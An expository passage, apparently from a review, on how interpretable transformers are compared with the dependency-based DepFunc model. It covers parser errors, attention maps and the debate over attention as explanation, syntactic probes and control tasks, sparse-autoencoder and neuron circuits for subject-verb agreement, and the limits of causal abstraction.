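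A parser can get most words right and still make a mistake in many sentences. One of Kuncoro and colleagues' networks, which is also a parser, attached 95.8% of words to the correct head in English newspaper text, and got both the head and the label right for 94.6%. These were among the best results at the time, and newer parsers have probably improved on them. At 94.6% per word, a 20-word sentence would have a completely correct tree only about a third of the time if errors were independent (0.946²⁰ ≈ 0.33). Errors tend to cluster, so the true share is likely higher. The share is likely to be lower for text unlike the news, and *Pushdown Layers* notes that many languages have no good constituency parser.

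A model's accuracy may not reveal that its trees are bad. Williams and colleagues trained one Tree-LSTM together with its own parser and gave another the trees from a standard parser. The two sets of trees shared only about 70% of their phrases, yet the networks' accuracies were 68.1% and 68.2%. On a task where the tree hardly matters, a parser can be wrong quite often without noticeably affecting accuracy, but its errors would mislead anyone who reads the trees to find out why the model gave its answer.

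Finding out why a parser made a mistake can be as hard as explaining a transformer. DepFunc's parser uses hand-written rules, so someone can look for the rule that produced a bad link. But Tai and colleagues took their dependency trees from a neural parser, and the 95.8% figure came from the network whose composition function Kuncoro and colleagues found hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues used Benepar, an attention-based parser trained on news text, and did not measure how its errors affected their models. In a system like theirs, a reader can see that the parser attached "with the telescope" in the wrong place, but finding out why means explaining a second network that doesn't itself follow a tree.

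## Attention weights as an explanation

A transformer does not need a syntax tree, but its attention weights can be drawn as a diagram that looks a little like one. Each attention head computes a weight between 0 and 1 for every pair of words in a sentence, and the largest weights are drawn as lines between the words. Many researchers have used these diagrams, called attention maps, to explain what a model did. How much a map explains depends on how the model uses the weights.

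### From queries and keys to a weighted sum

When a layer begins, every word has a current vector. An attention head multiplies this vector by three tables of numbers learned in training, which gives the word a query, a key and a value. The names come from information retrieval. The head compares one word's query with the keys of all the words, and takes most from the values of the words that match best:

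*αᵢⱼ* = exp(*qᵢ* · *kⱼ*) / Σ*ₗ* exp(*qᵢ* · *kₗ*)

*oᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ*

The dot between *q* and *k* means multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the results, which gives a score. The first formula turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the second uses the weights to add up the values. (Most transformers also shrink the scores by a fixed factor first.)

In this invented example, a head updates *beat* in "Federer beat Nadal". The query for *beat* is (1, 1).

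| Word | Key | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Federer* | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.67 | (4, 0) | (2.7, 0.0) |
| *beat* | (1, −1) | 0 | 0.09 | (1, 1) | (0.1, 0.1) |
| *Nadal* | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 4) | (0.0, 1.0) |
| Sum | | | 1.00 | | (2.8, 1.1) |

This arithmetic is about as easy as DepFunc's, and a reader can trace nearly all of the 2.8 to *Federer*. But the two dimensions have no names, and the query and keys come from learned tables. Gamallo also points out that the head adds up only words in the sentence, whereas DepFunc uses absent words too, such as the other verbs that take *Nadal* as their object. If a transformer has anything like selectional preferences, they must be in its learned numbers.

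Each head in a layer has its own tables. The layer joins the heads' outputs into one list, multiplies it by another table and adds the result to the word's current vector. A feed-forward network then processes each word's vector separately, and the layer adds that result too. The layer rescales the vector after each addition. Because each step adds to the vector instead of replacing it, information can reach the next layer without going through the heads. The vector for *beat* therefore keeps much of its earlier content even though this head gave *beat* a weight of only 0.09. An attention map leaves out this vector and the feed-forward networks, which hold about two thirds of each layer's learned numbers.

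### What 1,178 vectors amount to

Gamallo's count for one word in the large BERT can now be checked:

| Kind of vector | Number |
|---|---|
| Static vector, before and after adding position | 2 |
| Queries, 16 heads × 24 layers | 384 |
| Keys | 384 |
| Values | 384 |
| Outputs, one per layer | 24 |
| Total | 1,178 |

The sum is right, but it depends on which vectors are counted. Adding each head's weighted sum, the running vector halfway through each layer and the inner vector of each feed-forward network brings it to 1,610. Each head computes a word's query, key and value directly from the word's running vector, so they contain no information that the running vector lacks. Leaving them out of the original sum gives 26.

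DepFunc uses many vectors too. If 50 verbs take *ball* as their object and 50 nouns occur as the object of *catch*, then "catch a ball" involves 100 class vectors, two static vectors, two sums and two results, or 106 in all. Neither model is simulatable in Lipton's sense, but DepFunc is easier to follow, even if the class had 1,000 verbs, because each of its vectors has a description.

Gamallo also complains that it is unclear what the vectors encode. That complaint depends on the available evidence, and by 2023 researchers had found some clues in the attention weights.

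### Heads that track grammatical relations

Gamallo illustrates attention with made-up weights for "Give me love not money", where *love* attends mostly to its verb, *give*, and to *money*, which has the same grammatical role. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) tested whether real heads behave like this by examining the 144 heads of the smaller BERT. For each head, the study treated the other word with the highest weight as a word's predicted grammatical partner, and compared these predictions with the syntax trees of newspaper sentences. The baseline always picked the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word.

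Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, ran a similar test on the large BERT with different sentences, ignoring the direction of each link. These are the percentages of correct guesses for the best head on each relation:

| Relation | Smaller BERT | Baseline | Large BERT | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner, as in "the ball" | 94.3 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 56.7 |
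| Direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 40.5 |
| Adjective, as in "red car" | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 |
| Subject | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 40.4 |
| Adverb | 48.8 | 40.2 | 62.6 | 57.6 |

The result for objects is striking because nobody trained these heads to find objects. For adjectives and adverbs, the best heads did only a little better than guessing by distance. Even a good head doesn't always match the treebank. One head links possessives through the *'s*, whereas the treebank links the noun before it. Clark and colleagues counted the head's choice as correct.

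No single attention head tracked all the relations. The best head in the smaller BERT attached 34.5% of all words correctly, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word. Htut and colleagues also built a complete tree from each head's weights. The best trees were not much better than a chain of neighbouring words, even though the method started from the correct root.

Combining attention heads recovers syntax better than using a single head. *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020) surveys attempts at both. Trees from a single head of a translation model attached at most 38.9% of words correctly, against 35.1% for the baseline. Trees from averaged BERT heads reached 52%. Clark and colleagues trained a probe to weight all of BERT's heads, which gave 61%, or 77% if the probe could also use static word vectors. A good parser gets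 about 95%. The share of a model's heads classed as syntactic ranged from none to 46% across studies, depending largely on how each study defined the term.

BERT's attention contains a good deal of grammatical information, but a single attention map shows only a fragment of it. Combining the fragments required a second model trained on human-annotated syntax trees, so the resulting explanation is post hoc.

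These early results come from BERT-type and translation models, mostly on English. Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, built trees from single heads of a multilingual BERT in 18 languages. Ignoring direction, the best head found 47% of the links in English, compared with 36% for a baseline that joins neighbouring words. In French, the figures were 41% and 40%. After further training on parsing, the best head's score rose to 71% in English but fell to 38% in Chinese, below the baseline. The researchers tested the heads on the same sentences they had used for training, so the results show that attention can hold much of a tree, but not how well it would do so for new sentences.

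*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) finds that agreement, such as that between subject and verb, mainly involves the feed-forward parts of language models. Looking only at attention would therefore miss much of how a model handles agreement. Attention matters more for relations that can span a longer distance, such as the one between a question word and the gap it fills.

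*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles and concluded that transformers learn a lot about syntax, but that little is known about how they use it. BERT and its variants supplied 58% of the results. In 81% of cases, the articles relied on observation alone, without changing anything inside the model to see what happened.

### A high weight can contribute very little

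Clark and colleagues noticed that BERT's heads often attend to a marker that separates passages of text. In layers 6 to 10, this marker received more than half of all attention, though it made up only about one token in 64. They suggested that a head attends to the marker when the head's function does not apply. In the head that links objects to their verbs, for example, words other than nouns mostly attended to the marker.

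This is possible because a word's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value. If the value of *Federer* in the example with *beat* changes from (4, 0) to (0.1, 0) and everything else stays the same, *Federer* still has a weight of 0.67 but contributes only (0.07, 0). The output becomes about (0.2, 1.1), and most of it comes from *Nadal*, which has a weight of 0.24. The attention map doesn't change, so a reader would still conclude that *beat* had drawn mainly on *Federer*.

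*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured both attention weights and the lengths of value vectors in BERT. For the separator token, high weights tended to go with short vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the token contributed little. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, so their weights are less misleading. But common words had shorter vectors than rare ones, so a word like *the* usually contributes less than its weight suggests.

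Something similar happens in newer models. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that heavy weight on the first token keeps large language models from mixing the words' information too much. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains why this works when that token has a short value vector. A head's output can't be longer than the weighted average length of the value vectors. With 90% of the weight on a value of length 0.1 and 10% on values of length 4, the output is at most 0.09 + 0.4 = 0.49 long, so the head barely changes the running vector. But it may not be safe to ignore such tokens altogether. *BOS Summary* (2026), on models that handle images and text, cites recent work arguing that these tokens carry information that affects the output.

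### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, three groups of researchers tested whether attention weights explain a model's decisions, using simpler models than transformers. Typically, an LSTM produced a vector for each word in a text, a single attention layer computed a weighted sum of these vectors, and a classifier made a decision from the sum. Researchers often presented the weights as a heat map of the words responsible for the decision.

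Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if the heat map is a faithful explanation, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance. One such measure is the gradient, or how much the output would change if the input changed slightly. The average rank correlation between an LSTM's attention weights and the gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across their datasets. It rose to between 0.48 and 0.84 when they replaced the LSTM with a simple network that processed each word separately.

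Jain and Wallace also reasoned that different weights should lead to a different prediction. In one negative film review, the LSTM model put most weight on *waste*. They found another set of weights that emphasised *was* and gave practically the same prediction. Such alternatives were easy to find in most of the datasets, and shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the prediction. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, probably because a few words reveal the diagnosis.

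Changing the attention weights can leave the prediction almost the same, probably because the LSTM has already combined information from across the review in each word's vector. Suppose that after the LSTM reads the review, *waste* has a sentiment score of −3.0, *was* has −2.9 and *movie* has −2.8. Attention weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a weighted average of −2.97. Swapping the weights of *waste* and *was* gives −2.90. The heat map now highlights a neutral word, but the prediction has hardly changed because the vector for *was* already reflects the whole review.

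In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding standard and tested only whether the weights correctly rank the attention layer's own inputs. They removed inputs from trained classifiers and checked whether the decision changed. In models that attended to whole sentences, the decision usually stayed the same whether they removed the sentence with the highest weight or a random one. On one dataset, removing the top sentence changed 9.2% of decisions and removing a random one changed 1.8%, so the weights were informative but far from decisive.

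Serrano and Smith then removed inputs one at a time until the model's decision changed. If attention ranks inputs well, removing those with the highest weights first should change the decision after only a few removals. But in every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In models without that mixing, attention generally did as well as the gradients or better. This supports the idea that mixing causes much of the problem, which is a concern for transformers because they mix information between words in every layer.

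Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights without changing the network that computes them. Jain and Wallace had also searched for new weights separately for each text, and an average film review has 179 words, so it is easy to find some combination that gives the same result. A second explanation also does not make the first one false, and Wiegreffe and Pinter regard attention as *an* explanation, not the only one.

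They also tested whether the models needed attention by giving every word the same weight. On one set of news articles, the score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 (out of 1), so changing the weights there could not show much about whether attention explains the predictions. On the diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

For a fairer test, they trained complete models to make the same predictions as the originals with different attention. This worked, though the weights could not differ as much as Jain and Wallace's had. They then gave various sets of weights to a simple network that saw each word without its context:

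| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Sentences from film reviews | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network on every task, while the alternative weights usually did much worse. So the original weights pick out useful words, but a word can be useful for a task without being the reason for a particular decision. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their results should worry anyone looking for the one faithful explanation in attention. They defend attention mainly as a source of plausible explanations, whose plausibility would need to be tested on people.

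Both sides found models that reach the same predictions with different attention weights, but they disagree about whether an explanation has to be unique. Jain and Wallace's demand for uniqueness seems too strict when a text contains several good reasons for the same decision. Serrano and Smith's evidence does not depend on uniqueness, and it is harder to rebut.

None of the three groups tested attention like BERT's, which has many heads in many layers. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, ran a comparable experiment on GPT-2, an early text-generating transformer. Earlier work had identified four heads that consistently attend from a verb to its subject. Timkey and Linzen gave the model sentence openings such as "The woman by the window is" and compared the probabilities of *amused*, which suits the woman, and *dusty*, which suits the window. Their scale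 runs from 0, where the model treats *window* as the subject, to 1, where it treats *woman* as the subject.

GPT-2 averaged 0.94. When the researchers forced all four heads to attend only to the wrong noun, the average fell to 0.72, so the model still mostly favoured the right one. By this measure, the effect was not reliably larger than when they did the same to four random heads. A second measure, based on the probabilities of all possible next words, showed a larger effect for the subject heads. The study covers only one small model and 48 English sentences of one type, but it shows that a head can track a relation closely even when the model doesn't mainly rely on that head for it, perhaps because the same information also reaches the verb by other routes.

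### The same question for a dependency link

An attention weight records exactly how strongly one head drew on one position. A weight of zero rules out a direct contribution through that head. A high weight does not prove that the word at that position affected the output, because the value vector may be close to zero, the position may already contain information from other words, or later steps may not use the result.

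A dependency link has some of the same limits. The link from *beat* to *Nadal* in DepFunc's tree does not show what the combination produces or how strongly *Nadal* affects *beat*. DepFunc multiplies vectors position by position, so if the stored vector for verbs that take *Nadal* as their object is close to zero, the link nearly wipes out the verb's vector. For example, multiplying (3, 2) by (0, 0) gives (0, 0), whereas adding them, as attention does, leaves (3, 2) unchanged. The tree looks the same whether the link wipes out the verb's vector or works as intended.

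The link does have two advantages. First, its label names the relation, whereas researchers had to discover that a particular head in BERT tracks objects and check how often it does. Second, the link is the only route by which *Nadal* can affect *beat*, so deleting it from DepFunc's tree guarantees that the new vector for *beat* does not depend on *Nadal*. Redirecting four heads in GPT-2 could not guarantee this. Tree-based networks that first read the whole sentence with an LSTM lose the second advantage.

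## Finding syntax and other computations inside a transformer

When Timkey and Linzen redirected GPT-2's four subject heads to the wrong noun, the model still mostly favoured the right one, so it must have got information about the subject from elsewhere. The most likely source is the vectors that pass from layer to layer. Researchers train probes to recover properties such as part of speech from these vectors. More demanding methods change the vectors and measure the effect on the output, or divide them into smaller parts and work out how the parts interact.

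### Recovering a tree from the vectors

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether BERT's vectors contain whole dependency trees. They described each tree by the number of links between every pair of words. In "Federer beat Nadal", each name is one link from *beat* and two links from the other name. Joining the words that are one link apart reproduces the tree. Distance in the tree can differ greatly from distance in the sentence. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", an example from *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, *store* is next to *was* but four links away from it, while *chef* is one link from *was*.

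A word's vector has to hold much more than syntax, so the probe first multiplies it by a table of numbers, *B*, which can pick out the relevant part. The probe's estimate of the distance between words *i* and *j* is

*d*(*i*, *j*) = ‖*B*(*hᵢ* − *hⱼ*)‖²

where *hᵢ* and *hⱼ* are the two words' vectors. Training adjusts *B* so that these estimates come as close as possible to the true distances in sentences with human-drawn trees.

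Suppose the vectors are (1, 0, 5) for *Federer*, (0, 0, 1) for *beat* and (0, 1, 7) for *Nadal*, and that *B* keeps only the first two numbers of each.

| Pair | Links apart | Squared distance, whole vectors | Squared distance after *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Federer*, *beat* | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| *beat*, *Nadal* | 1 | 37 | 1 |
| *Federer*, *Nadal* | 2 | 6 | 2 |

In the whole vectors the two names are closest, perhaps because both are tennis players. After *B*, the distances match the tree exactly.

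On newspaper sentences the probe was not trained on, trees built from the large BERT's vectors contained 82.5% of the correct links, ignoring direction. Joining each word to its neighbour gave 48.9%, and a network with an untrained layer gave 59.8%. A second probe used the lengths of the vectors to estimate each word's depth in the tree, and found the root about 90% of the time. Accuracy stopped improving once *B* kept 64 to 128 of the 1,024 dimensions, so the tree takes up only a small part of the vector space.

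This is impressive for a model that was not trained on parse trees. But the structural probe does not recover grammatical labels such as subject and object. The words in "Federer beat Nadal" and "Nadal beat Federer" have the same depths and the same distances from each other, so even a perfect structural probe could not show that BERT's vectors record who won.

### How much the probe learned by itself

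The probe is trained on human-drawn trees, so some of its accuracy may come from its own training rather than from the transformer. To check this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same in every sentence, and trained the probe to predict it. These labels have nothing to do with language, so the probe has to memorise them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

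They tried this with part-of-speech labels on vectors from ELMo, an LSTM-based network that predates BERT. These are their results for three probes, in percent:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three perform equally well on the real labels, but the large network could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising words. Selectivity can also change which layer appears to contain more information about the labels. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that it makes individual words easier to identify.

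The control task also has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that random labels remove ambiguity. The English word *love* can be a noun or a verb, but it has only one label in the control task, so the best model for that task just memorises each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random labels dropped substantially when the vectors came from an untrained model, so the control score depends on the vectors as well as the probe. Control tasks remain in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, presents selectivity as a baseline for probes. Low selectivity is a good reason to distrust a probe, but high selectivity is weaker evidence in its favour.

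Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, avoided the problem by not training a probe. They hid one word, recorded BERT's vector for the gap, then hid a second word and measured how far the first word's vector moved. They repeated this for every pair of words to measure how much each word affects the others, then used a standard algorithm to turn the results into a tree. Even with the correct root supplied, these trees attached only 41.7% of words to the right head, compared with 35.0% for a simple chain linking adjacent words. Ignoring direction, the figures were 52.1% and 39.9%. Some of the mismatches are only differences of convention, as in "on Sunday", where the method made *on* the head but the treebank uses *Sunday*. Still, the method recovered far less of the tree than Hewitt and Manning's trained probe, although the two were tested on different sentences.

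A model might also not use a tree that its vectors encode. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained syntax probes on 32 transformers with up to 8 billion parameters and tested the same models on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 minimal pairs in which a model should give the grammatical sentence the higher probability. If probes measure what a model knows about syntax, models with better probe scores should do better on BLiMP. But probe scores accounted for at most about 5% of the differences in the models' BLiMP scores, which could easily be chance. In hard cases of subject-verb agreement and similar patterns, the probe's success or failure at finding the crucial link matched the model's success or failure at choosing the right sentence only 40% to 60% of the time.

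Agarwal and colleagues also trained a control probe to recover similarities between static word vectors, which don't depend on a sentence's syntax. Its scores were still closely related to the models' results on one of the grammar tests. A relationship between one probe and one test is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the information the probe recovers. The models' BLiMP scores varied little in places, which makes any relationship harder to detect, but a probe that cannot predict behaviour does little to explain it.

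### What the research on syntax adds up to

Graichen and colleagues collected 3,074 results from their 337 articles, which go up to July 2025. The models averaged 72% on BLiMP, where guessing gives 50%, and the best model equalled or beat people in 7 of 11 categories. Most models did well on agreement, with a median above 85% in every agreement category. They did worse where grammar depends on meaning, such as in deciding which noun *himself* can refer to or where a word like *ever* can occur. The medians for these categories were below 75%. A model that composes meanings by grammar ought to help here.

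Performance also depends on the language. Graichen and colleagues ranked languages on a five-level scale of digital resources and found that accuracy was about 7 percentage points higher with each level. They also found that 69% of the articles they reviewed tested only English.

Studies of the models' internals are just as positive. Probes recovered syntactic information in 85% of 147 studies, and 79% of 140 papers on internal mechanisms reported clear support. Graichen and colleagues acknowledge that journals and conferences may favour positive results. Probes' success hardly varied across grammatical phenomena, although the models' behaviour did. If probes find syntax equally well where models handle it badly, their success cannot show that a model uses it. Testing whether a model uses syntax requires an experiment, but most of the articles relied on observation alone.

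### Changing a vector and watching the output

Such an experiment uses two sentence openings that differ in one respect, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". A transformer should continue the first with *is* and the second with *are*. The researcher runs the model on both, then runs it on the first again, but replaces one internal vector with the corresponding vector from the second. If the model now gives *are* a higher probability than *is*, that vector affects the choice of verb. A probe can't show this, because it can detect information that the rest of the network doesn't use.

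*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) studied agreement in English and Spanish in Gemma 2B, a small model from Google. According to Graichen and colleagues, Ferrando and Costa-jussà shifted the model's internal vectors for Spanish sentences in a direction taken from English ones, and the predicted Spanish verb switched between singular and plural. This is evidence that the model uses one representation of number for both languages, and it is much better evidence than a probe could give.

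Causal abstraction extends this idea from single vectors to whole algorithms. A researcher writes down a simple procedure, such as "store the subject's number, then choose the verb form to match", and proposes where the network stores each value. If the proposal is right, changing a value in the procedure should have the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. The researcher measures how well the procedure describes the network by the percentage of these changes that have the same effect in both. Lorenz and Tull point out that the network is perfectly known, unlike the weather or the brain. Researchers can run any experiment on it, so the difficulty is choosing the right description.

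### Dividing a vector into features

Whole vectors are poor units for such a description, because each one mixes many kinds of information. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network trained to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write this as

*x* = Σ*ᵢ fᵢvᵢ* + *b* + *ε*

Here *x* is the original vector, each *vᵢ* is a direction called a feature, *fᵢ* is how strongly that feature is active, *b* is a constant and *ε* is the error, the part of *x* that the features don't capture. Training penalises both the error and the total activity of the features, much as NNSE does for word vectors. Marks and colleagues' autoencoders have 64 times as many features as the vector has numbers.

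Suppose *x* is (3.1, 3.9), *b* is zero, and the list includes the direction (0.6, 0.8), which is mostly active on plural nouns. Five times that direction is (3, 4), so the autoencoder can represent *x* as "plural noun, strength 5", with an error of (0.1, −0.1). If the label is right, a reader can understand this description, unlike the two original numbers.

A transcoder is similar, but it describes a computation instead of a vector. It takes a feed-forward network's input and predicts the network's output using a long list of features, few of which are active at once. Transcoders can show how features in one layer produce features in the next.

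To build a circuit, Marks and colleagues estimate how much each feature affects the choice between two verb forms when its value is replaced with its value from the other sentence. They keep the features with the largest effects, then estimate the features' effects on one another in the same way. To test the circuit, they set everything outside it to its average value and measure how much of the model's performance remains. On their scale, 1 is the performance of the whole model and 0 is its performance with everything averaged.

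One circuit in Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, handles agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like does". Some features detect the number of *athlete* and directly promote matching verbs. Others detect the start of a clause or phrase that modifies the subject, and the model uses them to carry the number of *athlete* to the end of the relative clause. A linguist could understand and dispute this account. But the circuit has 86 parts and scores only 0.21, so most of the model's performance depends on something outside it.

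Larger circuits score higher, but part of their performance comes from the autoencoder's errors. Marks and colleagues treat each error as a part that can belong to a circuit, and removing the errors from the running vectors severely disrupted the model. In Pythia-70M, the errors made up between 1% and 15% of the variation in the vectors. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* found a similar effect in the larger Gemma-2 2B, where removing the errors from an agreement circuit destroyed the model's performance. Restoring a small group of features from the later middle layers fully recovered it. The errors are therefore not just noise, and may contain intermediate steps that the autoencoder failed to separate.

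### From *keys* to *are*

The easiest agreement circuit to follow comes from *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026). It is built from neurons, the individual numbers in the inner vector of a feed-forward network, rather than with sparse autoencoders. The circuit contains 18 neurons and one attention head from Pythia-1B, whose 16 layers each have 8 heads and 8,192 neurons.

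Given "The keys to the cabinet", it works like this:

1. At the word *keys*, ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 are highly active because the noun is plural. They are hardly more active for *key* than for words that are not nouns, so the circuit represents singular mostly as the absence of plural. (Layers are numbered from 0, and Yao and colleagues think layer 0 may first work out the number.)
2. In layer 13, head 7 carries this information from *keys* to *cabinet*, the position from which the model predicts the next word. The head's output has 256 dimensions, but a single direction in it carries nearly all of the effect.
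3. At *cabinet*, eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 use the information to adjust the verb. Some promote *are*, while others push against it, for reasons that remain unclear.

Yao and colleagues tested the circuit on 192 pairs of sentences. For each sentence, they divided the probability of the correct verb by that of the wrong verb and took the logarithm. The last column converts the average of these logarithms back into a ratio.

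| Change to the circuit | Average logarithm | Probability of the correct verb relative to the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.48 | 32 times |
| Its values replaced by their averages | 0.76 | 2 times |
| Its values swapped for those from the other sentence | −2.29 | One tenth |

The averages reduce the logarithm from 3.48 to 0.76, which removes 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb. Yao and colleagues call this percentage the circuit's necessity. A complete reversal would take the logarithm from 3.48 to −3.48. The swap takes it to −2.29, or 83% of the way, and this percentage is the circuit's sufficiency. On 80 sentences from Wikipedia, the two figures were 73% and 82%, so the circuit is not limited to sentences about keys and cabinets. However, it failed when an adverb came before the verb.

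Without the circuit, the model still favors the correct verb two to one. Yao and colleagues say the circuit is only part of the mechanism. Another head in layer 15 and some neurons at the preposition also carry grammatical number. The researchers found the circuit partly by hand, starting from 21 likely neurons and dropping three that made little difference.

For syntax, the larger gap is that the experiments do not explain how head 7 picks out *keys* and not *cabinet*. The paired sentences differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, so they show how the model carries the subject's number once it has found the subject. Finding the subject depends on the query the head computes at *cabinet*, and the circuit leaves out the earlier layers that prepare that query. In a dependency tree, the link labelled "subject" would identify *keys* directly.

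The circuit may not carry over to other models either. Early in training, Pythia-1B used two heads in layer 15 for the same job, and many of the same neurons later switched to the head in layer 13. Yao and colleagues also followed ten training runs of a smaller model. Each run relied on a small set of heads, and the set changed during training. The model's accuracy stayed about the same throughout, so nobody could have detected the change from its answers.

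### Larger models and practical use

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found agreement circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about eight times as many parameters as Pythia-1B. About 200 neurons recovered nearly all of the model's performance on four types of sentence, and removing them left almost none. In questions that take two steps, such as finding which state a city is in and then naming that state's capital, small groups of neurons represented the intermediate steps, and changing these neurons changed the answer. Lindsey and colleagues had found similar steps in 2025 using a transcoder that spans several layers.

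These methods work on models that people use, and on more than grammar. But the most advanced models of late 2026 are probably much larger than 8 billion parameters, and each circuit explains only one behaviour. Researchers usually have to choose a behaviour in advance and write pairs of sentences that isolate it. Marks and colleagues automated the search and produced circuits for thousands of behaviours that a program had picked out, but someone still has to interpret the circuits. Even together, these results don't explain how a model gets from a whole sentence to its meaning.

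A partial account can still be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise people's professions from text in which gender predicted profession perfectly, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. A person then read the features in its circuit, judged which had nothing to do with the profession, and removed them. These are the results on balanced data, in percent:

| Classifier | Correct about profession | Correct for the worst group |
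|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 24.4 |
| After removing features | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| After removing features and retraining | 93.1 | 89.0 |

The groups are male and female professors and nurses. Nobody had to collect new examples or know beforehand that gender was the problem. The person needed only to understand the features well enough to choose the right ones, and the classifier's improvement shows that they did. DepFunc lacks this sort of evidence. Someone could try the same thing there, for example by deleting *police* from the usual subjects of *fire* and checking whether the scores for sentences about managers improve.

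### When the parts depend on the method

A sparse autoencoder is itself a trained network, and a different one could divide the same vectors into different features. Arora and colleagues list two known faults. One concept can be split across several features, and a feature can fail to activate where a more specific one activates instead. A label such as "plural noun" may therefore be wrong in ways that do not show up in the examples used to choose it.

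Marks and colleagues still had a good reason to use features. In Pythia-70M, they needed about 1,500 neurons to recover half of the performance on agreement, but fewer than 100 features and error terms. Paid raters also found the features easier to interpret than the neurons. Arora and colleagues found that much of the difference in circuit size came from where earlier work had measured the neurons. A feed-forward network computes each of its inner numbers separately, then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. Measuring before the mixing instead of after made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with the features.

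Learned word vectors have the same problem, since their dimensions mean little after a rotation. The network's design gives each number a separate role before the mixing, but nothing ties meanings to particular numbers afterwards. Another advantage of neurons is that they introduce no approximation error, because they are the network's own values.

Defenders of these methods can reply that neurons and features may both be correct descriptions of the same model. Researchers can use either kind of circuit to predict what will happen when someone changes the model, and both did well in such tests. That seems a fair answer if the aim is to predict or control a model. It is less satisfactory for a reader who wants to know what the model's parts *are*, because the answer may be 200 neurons or several dozen features with different names. Researchers would also need to test Arora and colleagues'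 neurons with people before anyone could say that a small circuit is readable.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

A more fundamental objection concerns causal abstraction, where claiming that a network follows an algorithm requires a map between the network's vectors and the algorithm's stored values. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions.

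One of those assumptions is that different inputs produce different internal vectors, which suggests why the result holds. A complicated enough map can identify the input from its vector and then compute the algorithm's values itself, so the network only has to give each input a different vector. Hewitt and Liang's large probe had much the same problem, since it could learn random labels from any vectors that identified the words.

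Sutter and colleagues also showed that this happens in practice. In their task, a model reads something like "Alice and Bob went home, and Bob gave a book to" and should continue with *Alice*. Using complicated maps, they matched an algorithm for this task to language models with random, untrained weights, and 100% of the swaps came out as the algorithm predicted. These models cannot do the task, so the match doesn't show how they work.

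Allowing only linear maps, which most studies use, avoids this problem, as Sutter and colleagues agree. But a linear map can find only information that the network stores linearly, and there is good evidence that networks store some information in other ways. Slightly more complicated maps would find more of this information, but there is no agreed limit on how complicated they can be, which is the dilemma in the paper's title.

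Two of their results suggest a partial solution. As a model was trained, simpler and simpler maps were enough to match it to the algorithm, so a simple map is some evidence that the match is real. An untrained copy of the model can also serve as a control. If a map works just as well on the copy, the match doesn't reflect anything the model learned. Gauderis and colleagues go further and argue that current methods only approximate faithfulness, and that a better framework would build it into the structure of the explanation.

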